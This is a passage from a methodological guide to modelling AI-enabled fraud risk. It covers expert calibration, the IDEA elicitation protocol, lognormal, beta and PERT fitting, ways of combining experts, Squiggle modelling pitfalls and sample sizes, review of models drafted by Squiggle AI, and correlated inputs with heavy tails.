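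Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters gave 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature and missed 27% and 21% of the time, close to the correct 25%. They make the same kind of forecast every day and learn the outcome the next day. But in a study by Staël von Holstein of weather forecasts up to five days ahead, about 30% of outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 98% ranges. An expert on AI-enabled catastrophes gets no daily feedback, so there's little reason to expect Murphy and Winkler's result to carry over.

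In *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that experiments like these exaggerate the problem, because the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In one study, researchers asked some people for an 80% range and others for its two ends separately (a number they were 90% sure was too low, and one they were 90% sure was too high). The two methods should give the same range, but the ranges contained the truth 39% of the time with the first and 57% with the second. They also argue that it's often sensible to give up some accuracy to be more informative. If a friend asks when you'll arrive for dinner, "5:30ish" is more useful than "between 5 and 8", even if it's wrong more often.

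A reader of the post replied that people don't have to give 90% intervals in ordinary conversation, only when someone specifically asks for one. That seems right, but it doesn't help a modeler. If the software treats "5:30ish" as a 90% interval, the result will be wrong even if the answer was reasonable in conversation.

Because answers depend on wording, modelers may get better ones by naming the values and asking for the probabilities. Instead of asking for a 98% range for annual losses, a modeler would ask how likely losses are to exceed $1 million, $10 million and so on. When Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared the two approaches on general-knowledge quantities, people who supplied ranges missed the true value 34% of the time, compared with 5% for people who supplied probabilities for given values. But each group had only seven to nine members, and Murphy and Winkler's forecasters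 did slightly better when they supplied the ranges. People may also be able to infer roughly where the answer lies from the values listed.

### Whether training helps

Alpert and Raiffa showed their students how badly they had done, told them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" and gave them ten new questions. Misses fell from 39% to 23%, and in a separate group from 21% to 9%. More practice helps a bit more. Over four sessions with feedback after each, Schaefer and Borcherding's 22 students went from missing 39% of the time to 12%, a big improvement but still six times the correct rate of 2%.

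It's less clear what people learn. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three or four hours and teaches a couple of tricks for checking an estimate. One is to choose between winning $1,000 if your answer is right and spinning a wheel whose chance of paying $1,000 equals your stated confidence. If you'd rather spin the wheel, you are less confident than you said. Another is to assume that your answer is wrong and explain why.

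Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 interval questions and 20 true/false questions about city populations. Their 90% intervals were far too narrow at first and got much better. On the true/false questions, however, they started out underconfident and became more so. Analysts who improved on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course taught people to be less confident rather than to judge their own knowledge more accurately. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Most analysts took the second test within days, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

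The course used general-knowledge questions, so the habit of giving wider intervals transferred to a new subject, though it didn't become a general skill. That may be good enough for interval questions, since nearly everyone's intervals start out too narrow. But a risk model also contains many plain probabilities. An underconfident expert will tend to raise a 2% chance and lower a 98% chance, and if the model multiplies several of these raised estimates together, the result could be far too high.

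There is better evidence that training improves probability estimates for real events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Less than an hour of training improved participants' accuracy scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained control group. The tournament questions were about geopolitics and had answers fairly soon. Nobody knows whether the benefit extends to estimates about AI systems that don't exist yet.

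Modelers can also correct experts' numbers afterward. If an expert's 90% intervals have usually been half as wide as they should be, the modeler doubles their width. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that recalibrating and combining analysts' probabilities made them substantially more accurate, whereas training in a popular technique for weighing competing hypotheses did not. Lichtenstein and colleagues were more skeptical of such corrections. The questions used to measure an expert's bias have to be about as difficult as the real ones. Experts who suspect that their answers are being adjusted may start adjusting them first, and corrected probabilities may no longer add up to 100%. Rescaling easily fixes the last problem, but matching the difficulty of the questions is a serious problem for AI risk because nobody can say how hard the real ones are.

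### The IDEA protocol

A structured procedure can prevent some of these errors while the experts are still giving their answers. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes how to run it. Each expert investigates the questions and gives private answers. A facilitator then shows everyone the group's answers under codenames and has the experts question each other's reasoning. Afterward, each expert gives a second set of private answers, which the analyst combines mathematically. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree.

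Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, though adding experts beyond about 6 to 12 improves a group's performance only slightly. They also advise recruiting people with varied backgrounds, because age, publications and reputation poorly predict who will estimate well.

For each quantity, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
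3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the extremes first so that they don't start from a best guess and adjust too little. The evidence for this order is mixed. In an experiment by Selvidge that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, people who gave the middle of their distribution first had ranges that missed the true value 8% of the time, against 16% for those who started with the extremes. Selvidge asked for several percentiles instead of a best guess, so the result may not apply directly here, but both orders are worth testing on questions about AI.

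Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question when they ask for the probability of a single event, because people find it confusing to say how confident they are in a probability. Murray and colleagues keep all four questions, even for probabilities.

The fourth question is useful even though the analyst then converts everyone's range to the same level of confidence, because people are less overconfident when they choose the level themselves. In the study that introduced the format, quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, ranges converted to 80% confidence contained the truth 68% of the time. That is still overconfident, but much better than in earlier studies.

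The conversion multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by the desired confidence divided by the stated confidence. Suppose an expert thinks that 10% of impostors will get past a particular bank's voice check, with bounds of 2% and 30% and 70% confidence. For a 90% interval, the calculation is:

lower bound = 10 − (10 − 2) × 90/70 = −0.3%

upper bound = 10 + (30 − 10) × 90/70 = 35.7%

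A negative share of callers is impossible, so the analyst would cut the interval off at zero. But a lower bound of zero means that the check might stop everybody, and an expert who chose 2% as the lowest plausible value probably doesn't think that.

The formula also tends to make the upper bound too low. It widens the range by a factor of 1.29 to go from 70% to 90% confidence, but a bell-shaped distribution needs a factor of 1.59 because the additional probability lies in the thin tails. One way to deal with both problems is to work with the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the analyst converts the three figures to log odds, stretches each side by a factor of 1.59 and converts back, the interval is 0.7% to 49%. The same four answers now suggest planning for the possibility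 that about half the impostors get through.

Hemming and colleagues know their formula is crude. They use it mainly to draw graphs for the discussion, and ask experts to correct any range that doesn't match their beliefs. For a risk model, however, it's better to skip the conversion and fit a distribution directly to the range and confidence the expert gave.

Discussion among the experts can matter more than any of this. In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one put it at 0.5 or lower, but the other expert's estimate was so high that it raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

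Applying the protocol to AI involves some compromises. Hemming and colleagues suggest holding back background data until after the first round, because experts tend to anchor on the figures they see. Murray and colleagues instead give experts base rates and incident reports at the start. This is probably the right choice for AI because, as Jackson and colleagues say, experts struggle to give informed answers without data. However, it makes the experts' estimates less independent of the modelers' views.

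Few people know both AI and a field like cybercrime well, and Murray and colleagues need up to a month of part-time work from such experts for a single risk model. Jackson and colleagues consider superforecasters a possible substitute, but nobody has shown that these forecasters can judge very technical steps. Some teams also use AI models to simulate the experts.

### From a range to a distribution

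A computer needs a distribution to draw random values, because an interval alone doesn't specify how likely each value inside or outside it is. The choice of distribution matters most for quantities like money, where plausible values can differ by a factor of a hundred.

For those, a lognormal distribution is often a good choice. The logarithm of the quantity then follows a normal distribution, in which the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart. If the 90% interval runs from *a* to *b*, then:

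median = √(*a* × *b*)

σ = ln(*b*/*a*) / 3.29

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Suppose an expert thinks that a successful call to the bank costs between $1,000 and $100,000. The median is $10,000, and σ is ln(100)/3.29, or 1.40. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which comes to about $26,600. A modeler who enters the median as if it were the average loss would therefore underestimate total losses by more than half.

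The most likely value of this distribution, where its curve peaks, is the median divided by e^(σ²), or about $1,400. So an expert who has exactly this distribution in mind could truthfully give a "best guess" of $1,400 (the most likely value), $10,000 (the median) or $26,600 (the mean), depending on what they think the phrase means. The IDEA protocol doesn't define "best guess", and Hemming and colleagues warn that anyone fitting distributions has to settle its meaning with the experts. Murray and colleagues ask for the most likely value, but the median is probably easier to judge for a lopsided quantity like fraud losses.

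A lognormal has only two parameters, so the two bounds already determine the median. If the expert's own median is $40,000 instead of $10,000, the lognormal doesn't fit, and the modeler should ask why. Perhaps the expert is thinking of business accounts, where the typical loss is large but the balance limits it.

A lognormal is also a bad choice for a probability or a share, because it has no upper limit and simulated values could exceed 100%. The beta distribution stays between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, that control its shape. If an analyst initially considers every base rate equally likely and then sees *s* successes and *f* failures, their belief becomes a beta distribution with α = *s* + 1 and β = *f* + 1.

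Nine passes in 30 calls therefore give a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 22, whose 90% interval is the 19% to 45% from the record of reported crimes. The analyst's wider interval, 15% to 73% with a peak at 40%, is that of a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 4, which is what two passes in five calls would give. In effect, the analyst has treated all the records together as equivalent to about five of the calls that criminals will make next year. The analyst can use this number to check the interval, which is too wide if five seems far too low.

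The PERT distribution is a beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*, with a most likely value *m*. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. It suits quantities with real limits, such as how many calls a criminal group can make in a year. With a minimum of 100, a most likely value of 500 and a maximum of 1,500, the mean is 600.

A common way to misuse the PERT distribution is to enter an expert's 90% bounds as the minimum and maximum, which rules out values that the expert thought had, together, a 10% chance of occurring. Murray and colleagues avoid this by having the software find end points that put the expert's bounds at the right percentiles. But they use PERT for every quantity that isn't a probability, including the damage from an attack. Any PERT distribution has a maximum, so it can't represent a small chance of losses far beyond anything the expert mentioned.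 They list the lognormal as an alternative for costs and say they chose one family of distributions to keep the method simple.

None of these distributions will correct an interval that was too narrow, and the errors grow as the model combines its inputs. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised this problem with the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which put lognormal distributions on failure rates at each level of its analysis. Suppose a model multiplies four independent quantities, and an expert gives each one a 90% interval whose top is 4 times its bottom, when a calibrated expert would have said 16 times. The model's 90% interval for the product will then span a factor of 16, when it should span a factor of 256.

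### Combining experts

Suppose three experts estimate the probability that a criminal group will defeat a bank's new identity check this year, and they answer 1%, 5% and 30%. The modeler could combine them in at least three ways:

| Method | Result | If the lowest answer were 0.01% | If the highest answer were 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 12% | 11.7% | 32% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 1.3% | 14% |
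| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |

To get the geometric mean of odds, the modeler converts each probability to odds (about 0.010, 0.053 and 0.429), takes the cube root of their product (0.061), and converts the result back to a probability.

The arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities is right if one expert has the correct answer and each is equally likely to be that expert. It barely responds to the difference between 1% and 0.01% in one expert's answer, though that expert may have good reasons for being so confident. The geometric mean of odds does respond, but a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%. The median ignores how extreme the other answers are, which limits the influence of a careless expert but also that of an expert who alone has noticed something important.

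For catastrophic risks, the choice of method for combining expert estimates can easily change the result by a factor of two or more, so a modeler should choose the method before seeing the results and report the individual estimates. If the output is expected damage, the arithmetic mean seems like the safer default, because two very low estimates can't cancel out a high one. But it will overestimate the risk if the high estimates come from people who just avoid giving small numbers.

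Averaging experts' ranges can also hide their disagreement. Hemming and colleagues average the lower bounds, the best guesses and the upper bounds separately. If one expert's 90% interval is 1% to 3% and another's is 20% to 40%, the averaged interval is 10.5% to 21.5%, which consists mostly of values that both experts consider unlikely. Murray and colleagues instead pick one expert at random for each run of the simulation and draw every input from that expert's distributions. The combined interval then runs from a little over 1% to a little under 40%, so the disagreement is still visible. Using the same expert throughout a run also means that if someone is pessimistic about every step, the simulation includes runs where everything goes badly at once. Choosing a new expert for each step would mostly average that out.

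Hemming and colleagues defend averaging the bounds because it's simple and participants understand it, and they cite one study in which it did as well as more complicated methods. But they also cite Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) and Colson and Cooke (2017), who used data from 73 real elicitation studies and found that averaging did poorly compared with combining fitted distributions. Averaging the bounds seems hard to justify for AI risk, where experts often disagree by a factor of ten or more.

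All of these methods count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions from the same field, where the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above. The calibration score measures how plausible the actual pattern would be for a calibrated expert. An information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, except that anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets no weight. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

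The argument for this is that past performance on similar questions is the best guide to who will estimate well, and Hemming and colleagues report that it identified the most valuable experts in a forecasting tournament. Researchers have used Cooke's method to estimate, for example, how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

The benefit of performance weighting is hard to measure. The decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that an analyst who uses the same test questions to set the weights and judge the result will find that the weights work. A fairer test sets the weights using some of the questions and scores the combined estimate on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this across their collection of studies, and the weighted estimates generally beat equally weighted ones.

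With only a few test questions, the weights can still mostly reflect luck. On ten questions, someone whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of getting at least eight right, while a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer. The expert who knows the subject best can also give ranges that are too narrow, as the IT professionals did, and Cooke's method may then discard that person's accurate best guesses along with the bad ranges.

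A more specific worry about AI is that the test questions may measure the wrong skill. An expert who knows how many firms in a country reported ransomware attacks last year may not be good at judging what criminals will do with an unreleased AI system. Kelly and Mandel's analysts improved on one type of question about cities, but the improvement didn't carry over to another type. A more relevant test would be to ask experts how much AI helped people with a task in a recent study, before the results come out. Murray and colleagues already give their experts simple calibration exercises, so they could add questions like these with little extra work and check whether weighting experts by their answers changes the estimated risk.

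## Writing and running the model in Squiggle and other tools

Once each input has a distribution, a program such as Squiggle has to combine the distributions. According to Squiggle's *Introduction*, the language suits estimates that rest on intuition rather than on large datasets. Squiggle is free, runs in a web browser, and has a companion site, Squiggle Hub, where people save and share models. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit funded mostly by effective altruist donors, makes Squiggle.

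Squiggle's current version, 0.10.0, probably won't change much. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) announced that QURI would stop developing new software. Ozzie Gooen, who started the institute in 2019, was leaving to work at Google DeepMind, and no full-time staff remain. QURI will keep Squiggle Hub and Guesstimate running, and has enough committed funding for at least four years of basic upkeep. A team that needs a model for longer has some protection, because Squiggle models are plain text and the license in the notes that come with the code (QURI, *Squiggle language*) lets anyone copy and run the software.

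### A model of annual fraud losses

Here is a complete model. The figures are fictitious, and each range is a 90% interval.

```
// Annual loss from AI-assisted fraud, in 2026 US dollars

attempts = 1k to 100k        // attempts during the year
successRate = 0.001 to 0.1   // share that succeed: 0.1% to 10%
lossPerSuccess = 10k to 1M   // average loss per successful attempt

annualLoss = attempts * successRate * lossPerSuccess
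annualLoss
```

The text after each pair of slashes is a comment for human readers. The last line tells Squiggle which result to display.

Squiggle models mostly use the word `to` to express uncertain quantities. Squiggle's *Dist* reference page defines `a to b` as a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at *a* and its 95th at *b*, so the median of `1k to 100k` is 10,000 rather than the midpoint, 50,500. Both numbers must be above zero. An early version of Squiggle accepted ranges like −1% to 5%, and old examples that use them are still online, but a modeler now has to write `normal({p5: -0.01, p95: 0.05})` instead. An expert's 80% interval should be written as `lognormal({p10: 1k, p90: 100k})`, because `to` would treat it as a 90% interval and make the distribution too narrow.

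This model is a good test case because it has an exact answer. The product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal, with a median equal to the product of their medians. Each input spans a factor of 100, so the standard deviation of its logarithm is 1.40, as for the loss per call in the previous section. The squares of the standard deviations add:

σ² = 3 × 1.40² = 5.88, so σ = 2.42

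median = 10,000 × 1% × $100,000 = $10 million

90% interval = median divided and multiplied by e^(1.645 × 2.42), which is about 54

mean = median × e^(5.88/2), which is about 18.9 times the median

| | Annual loss |
| --- | --- |
| 5th percentile | $185,000 |
| Median | $10 million |
| Mean | $189 million |
| 95th percentile | $540 million |

There is only an 11% chance that losses exceed the mean.

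Someone without software might multiply the three lower ends together and then the three upper ends, but the result, $10,000 to $10 billion, is far too wide for a 90% interval. The $10 billion figure comes from setting attempts, success and loss per success all at their 95th percentiles, and the chance of all three being that high or higher is 1 in 8,000. Other combinations can also produce a loss above $10 billion, such as an extreme number of attempts with a fairly high success rate, but the total chance is still only about 1 in 450, which makes the range a 99.6% interval. In most simulated years, a high value for one input is combined with a middling or low value for another, and they partly cancel. Multiplying the end points would give the right interval only if the three inputs were always at the same percentile as each other.

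The model uses a lognormal for a probability, so about 1 in 2,000 values of `successRate` will be above 100%. The results table doesn't show this flaw. These impossible values contribute about 3% of the mean, which is tolerable here. But if the modeler had written `0.1 to 0.9`, 3.6% of the values would exceed 100%, with no warning in the output.

A beta distribution would avoid this, but Squiggle builds one from its two shape parameters or from a mean and standard deviation, not from a 90% interval. It's easier to put the range on the odds and convert back:

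```
odds = 0.001 to 0.111        // odds equivalent to 0.1% and 10%
successRate = odds / (1 + odds)
```

The success rate stays below 100% however large the odds become. The mean annual loss falls from $189 million to about $181 million, and the median and interval barely change.

The comment on `lossPerSuccess` also matters. The model treats the range from $10,000 to $1 million as uncertainty about the *average* loss. Suppose instead that the bank knows the average well and the range describes how much individual frauds differ. In a year with many frauds, large and small losses would mostly average out, so the average loss would be close to $266,000 (the mean of that lognormal), and the median annual loss would be about $27 million instead of $10 million. The same line of code can't represent both situations, so the modeler has to know which one the expert meant.

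### How Squiggle stores a distribution

Squiggle gets its results by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values for the inputs many times and computing the answer for each draw. The first four runs of the fraud model might look like this:

| Run | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Annual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,200 | 2.1% | $61,000 | $5.4 million |
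| 2 | 31,000 | 0.4% | $350,000 | $43.4 million |
| 3 | 9,000 | 0.9% | $18,000 | $1.5 million |
| 4 | 12,000 | 6.0% | $900,000 | $648 million |

Squiggle normally stores each variable as a sample set, which is one column of such a table and has 1,000 values by default. To multiply two variables, it multiplies their values row by row. Squiggle can also store a distribution as a formula (`Sym.normal`, for instance) or as points along a curve. It converts between formats automatically when a function needs a different one, but each conversion loses some information.

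Most of the surprising behavior in Squiggle is easier to understand with these columns in mind. Consider three lines that squiggle.c's *FOLK WISDOM*, the notes to a version of Squiggle written in C, uses as a puzzle:

```
a = 1 to 10
b = 2 * a
c = b / a
```

The value of *c* should be 2, but if the program draws new values for *a* in the last line, *c* becomes twice the ratio of two independent draws, with a 90% interval from about 0.4 to 10. Older versions of Squiggle could give either result. A reply in the GitHub discussion *Does Squiggle treat multiple instances of the same variable as independent variables?* traced the problem to how distributions were stored, since only sample sets let the program match values from the same run. Sample sets are now the default, so *c* is 2 in every run.

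A modeler can still cause the same error by writing a range twice. Suppose a bank wants to know how much it would save with a voice check that halves the success rate of fraud attempts. The modeler copies the fraud model, renames the variables, and divides the second success rate by two. Each pasted range, such as `1k to 100k`, creates a new column, so the program compares one simulated year without the check to a different year with it. In about 42% of runs, losses are higher with the check. Defining each uncertain quantity once and using its name everywhere else avoids this error, and the check then halves losses in every run.

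Functions can hide this mistake. Squiggle lets a modeler define a quantity as a function of time and plot its distribution for each year:

```
growth = 1.1 to 2            // attempts multiply by this every year
lossIn(year) = attempts * growth ^ year * successRate * lossPerSuccess
```

After three years, the median loss is about $33 million and the mean about $716 million. If the modeler moves the `growth` line inside the function, the plot for each year looks the same, apart from sampling noise, but the program now draws a new growth rate each time it evaluates the function. One run might combine rapid growth up to the second year with slow growth up to the third, so attempts appear to fall between those years in 27% of runs, compared with fewer than 2% when `growth` is outside the function. Having `growth` inside the function would therefore mislead anyone using the model to decide when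 to replace a voice check.

A mixture represents a choice between different possibilities. In the first section's example of deep uncertainty, one analyst expected fraud losses of $8 billion to $12 billion and another $200 billion to $400 billion. With equal weights, the mixture is:

```
mixture(8 to 12, 200 to 400, [0.5, 0.5])   // billions of dollars
```

For each run, the program picks one analyst at random, as Murray and colleagues do with their experts, so the result has two separate peaks. It's easy to write `0.5 * (8 to 12) + 0.5 * (200 to 400)` by mistake. That expression averages the two analysts' estimates within each run and gives a single peak, with a 90% interval from about $105 billion to $205 billion, mostly in the gap between their estimates. Both calculations have a mean of about $150 billion, so checking the mean won't reveal the mistake.

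Squiggle's output is still worth checking. Its developers warned on an early page, *Known Bugs*, that much of the language's math was imprecise, and gave a mixture of distributions with very different means as an example. That warning predates the current default format, but their introduction to the language still lists math bugs as likely.

Truncation removes values beyond a limit. `truncateRight(lossPerSuccess, 1M)` deletes every value above $1 million and fills the gaps with copies of randomly chosen remaining values, which reduces the mean loss per success from $266,000 to $167,000. This is the right method if larger losses are impossible. But if the bank limits each customer's transfers to $1 million, a fraud that would have taken $3 million takes $1 million instead, so the modeler should replace the values above the limit with $1 million. This gives a mean of $209,000. Truncation also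 scrambles the order of a column whenever it removes values, so the modeler should truncate an input before computing anything else from it.

Squiggle also drops samples when it combines columns of different lengths. A modeler can paste in a list of values from other software with `SampleSet.fromList`. If that list has 200 values and the other inputs have 1,000, Squiggle uses only the first 200 of each, so the whole result is based on 200 runs.

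### How many samples are enough

A simulation gives a slightly different mean each time it uses new random values. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. As a share of the mean, for a lognormal result from *n* samples, it is:

standard error / mean = √(e^(σ²) − 1) / √*n*

In the fraud model σ² is 5.88, so the top of the fraction is about 18.9.

| Samples | Standard error of the mean | In dollars |
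| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 60% | $113 million |
| 10,000 | 19% | $36 million |
| 100,000 | 6% | $11 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | $4 million |

With Squiggle's default of 1,000 samples, the mean of this model is close to useless. Losses above about $18 billion occur in only one in a thousand simulated years, but they account for a quarter of the true mean of $189 million. A run of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of including no year with losses that large, and the means from runs without one average only $141 million. A run that includes two or three such years can give a mean far above the true one.

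The percentiles are much steadier than the mean. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 10% for the median and 16% for the 95th percentile. Someone who checks only the interval while testing the model may conclude that 1,000 samples are enough, then publish a mean that is off by half. The remedy is to use more samples before reading off the mean, and to rerun the model with a different seed (the number that starts the random number generator), because the same seed can reproduce exactly the same error.

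More samples reduce only sampling error. If the expert had put the top of the range for loss per success at $2 million instead of $1 million, the mean annual loss would be about $367 million instead of $189 million. That change is much larger than the 2% error left after a million samples, and few experts could confidently choose between those two upper bounds.

### Choosing a tool

The fraud model is simple enough for almost any tool. For a real model, the choice of tool depends mostly on who has to read the model and whether it has to be fitted to data.

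| Task | Tool | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quick estimate with a few inputs, by people who don't program | Guesstimate | Large models become hard to manage |
| A model of up to a few hundred lines that outsiders should be able to check | Squiggle | Slow on large models, and no Bayesian inference |
| A large model with unusual distributions, built by an organization | Analytica | Commercial software, so some readers can't run the model |
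| A model that has to process datasets or sit inside other software | Python with NumPy, SciPy or squigglepy | More code to write and read |
| Estimating a model's inputs from observed outcomes | Stan or PyMC | Requires more statistical knowledge |

Analytica is a good choice when an expert's answers don't fit a standard shape, like the $40,000 median in the previous section that was too high for a lognormal. *UncertainLMH distribution* describes a function that fits a smooth curve through a low, median and high value. By default, these are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The function also accepts a lower and an upper limit, so it works for probabilities too. If the expert gives more than three percentiles, the modeler can use the more flexible distribution described in *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution*.

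Moving a model between tools can introduce errors because functions with the same name can need different inputs. In Squiggle, `1k to 100k` gives the same distribution as `lognormal(9.21, 1.40)`, where the numbers are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. The formula in Analytica's *Log-normal distribution* uses the median and the "geometric" standard deviation instead, so the same distribution becomes `LogNormal(10000, 4.06)`. Entering Analytica's numbers in Squiggle would produce a median of e^10,000, which is too large for the computer to store. The same mistake with small numbers might be harder to notice.

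Python users have to do the same conversion if they use NumPy or SciPy directly. The squigglepy package does it for them with its own version of `to`. It also has functions for combining several people's forecasts and correlating inputs.

Squiggle only runs a model forward, from inputs to results. Stan and PyMC can also run it backward, using Bayesian inference to revise the ranges for the inputs based on observed results. When the answer has a simple formula, a Squiggle user can work it out by hand. For example, nine successful calls out of 30 become `beta(10, 22)`, as in the previous section. But a bank that knows only that it lost $30 million last year would need Stan or PyMC to find which combinations of attempts, success rates and losses could have produced that total. The modeler can then move the resulting samples into Squiggle, in matching order and with equal column lengths, if readers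 would find a Squiggle model easier to explore.

There is some disagreement about whether Squiggle is needed. In the comments on QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI*, one reader argued that PyMC in a Marimo interactive notebook could be just as easy to explore. The reader thought PyMC would be somewhat more cumbersome for chaining a few distributions, but that the same model could later be extended to include inference. Gooen answered that the QURI team had seen promising languages and tools lose their developers, and that Squiggle's interface was already well suited to this kind of estimate.

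The first part of that answer no longer holds because Squiggle has lost its own full-time developers, but the second part still does. An economist who has never programmed can probably find the weak assumption in the short fraud model but might miss it in a longer Python file. Squiggle is still a sensible choice for a one-off model that outsiders need to criticize. A company that plans to update its risk model with new incident data for years would do better to start in Python.

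### Drafting a model with Squiggle AI

Squiggle AI writes models from a description in ordinary language. A user might type "estimate next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud at American banks" and get back a commented Squiggle program. QURI built it partly because even experts often struggled with the programming and made errors in their models.

The system sends the request to a language model along with detailed documentation of Squiggle, then works through up to four steps:

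1. The language model writes a first draft, including some tests.
2. If the program fails to run, the language model gets the error and tries to fix it, repeatedly if necessary.
3. It looks at the results and changes the program if a test fails or a number seems suspicious.
4. It improves the comments and layout.

Users can skip the last two steps or choose how many times to repeat them. At launch, a whole run cost 10 to 35 cents, took 20 seconds to three minutes, and usually produced 100 to 200 lines of code. QURI later reported that a newer language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could write about 500 lines. QURI has since moved the system to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

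Gooen, Squiggle AI's heaviest user at launch, found that the time needed to make a model fell from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes. But QURI had no measurements of the models' quality, partly because nobody knows the right answers to most of the questions. QURI reports that the ranges are often much too narrow, even though the instructions warn against overconfidence. It also reports that the models often leave out important considerations, and that several runs on the same question can give very different answers. Squiggle AI doesn't search the web, so any figure the user didn't supply comes from the language model's training.

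One published example estimates that smoking cigarettes gives a teenager $500 to $2,000 a year in "positive social capital", a range that QURI itself calls clearly overconfident. Another gives a 24% probability of a government "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence within a decade. QURI typically picked its examples from two or three attempts, so readers can't tell whether the other attempts at that question gave 5% or 60%. These reports describe the original version, and newer language models probably write better code. It's less clear that they choose better ranges, because a program can run without errors even when its intervals are too narrow.

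QURI's advice is to generate two to four models for each question, distrust the default distributions, and adjust the models heavily. The fraud model suggests some more specific checks:

- *Estimate the answer before reading the generated one.* Multiplying the three medians by hand gives $10 million. If the program reports a median of $10 billion, there is probably a mistake in the units.
- *Replace each input with a single number.* With 10,000 attempts, a 1% success rate and $100,000 per success, the answer must be exactly $10 million. With no attempts it must be zero, and doubling the attempts must double the loss.
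- *Look for the same range in two places.* This often means that the program is drawing one uncertain quantity twice.
- *Find a source for every range.* If a comment cites a report, open the report and check the number. If there isn't a source, an expert should supply the range without seeing the generated one first.
- *Inspect the extremes.* Look at the smallest and largest values of each variable for negative losses or probabilities above 100%, then increase the sample count and see whether the mean moves.

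Comparing several generated models is useful mainly for finding missing parts. If one model includes refunds from the bank and another doesn't, the user needs to decide whether refunds belong in the estimate. But if four models agree on losses of $20 million to $30 million, their agreement is weak evidence and doesn't justify a narrower interval, because the same language model may have made the same assumption four times.

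A team could also test its reviewers by planting errors in a generated program, as Murray and colleagues did in one reviewer's figures. It could move a decimal point, redefine a variable halfway down and delete one cause of loss. A reviewer who finds the decimal point but not the missing cause is checking the code but not the model. Missing causes are probably the more important errors to catch, since QURI reports that its system often leaves things out, and omissions don't trigger error messages.

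## Dependence, heavy tails and errors in the model itself

The short fraud model has an omission that a reviewer could easily miss, because it isn't in any line of the code. Squiggle draws attempts, success rate and loss per success independently. A year with an unusually large number of attempts is therefore no more likely than any other to have a high success rate. But all three probably depend on how good criminals' AI tools turn out to be. A modeler can add that with one shared factor:

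```
ability = 0.196 to 5.1       // quality of criminals' AI tools; median 1

attempts = ability * (1.96k to 51k)
successRate = ability * (0.00196 to 0.051)
lossPerSuccess = ability * (19.6k to 510k)
```

Each input keeps its old 90% interval, so an expert who checked them one at a time would notice no difference. But the inputs now tend to be high together or low together. The correlation between the logarithms of each pair is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two always move in step. The spread of the annual loss follows from:

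σ² = 3 × 1.40² × (1 + 2 × correlation)

A correlation of 0.5 doubles σ² from 5.88 to 11.76.

| Correlation | Median | 90% interval | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.25 | $10 million | $600,000 to $168 million | $43 million |
| 0 | $10 million | $185,000 to $540 million | $189 million |
| 0.25 | $10 million | $76,000 to $1.3 billion | $820 million |
| 0.5 | $10 million | $36,000 to $2.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
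| 1 | $10 million | $10,000 to $10 billion | $68 billion |

With a correlation of 0.5, the mean loss is 19 times what it was, and only about 4% of simulated years have losses that high.

This is an extreme case of a heavy tail. Half of the $3.6 billion comes from years in which losses exceed $1.3 trillion, and such years have a probability of about 3 in 10,000. A typical one has 500,000 attempts, half of which succeed and cause losses of $5 million each. The number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per success are each about five times the top of the expert's 90% interval for that quantity. These values come from the modeler's choice of a lognormal distribution, and nobody asked the expert about values this high.

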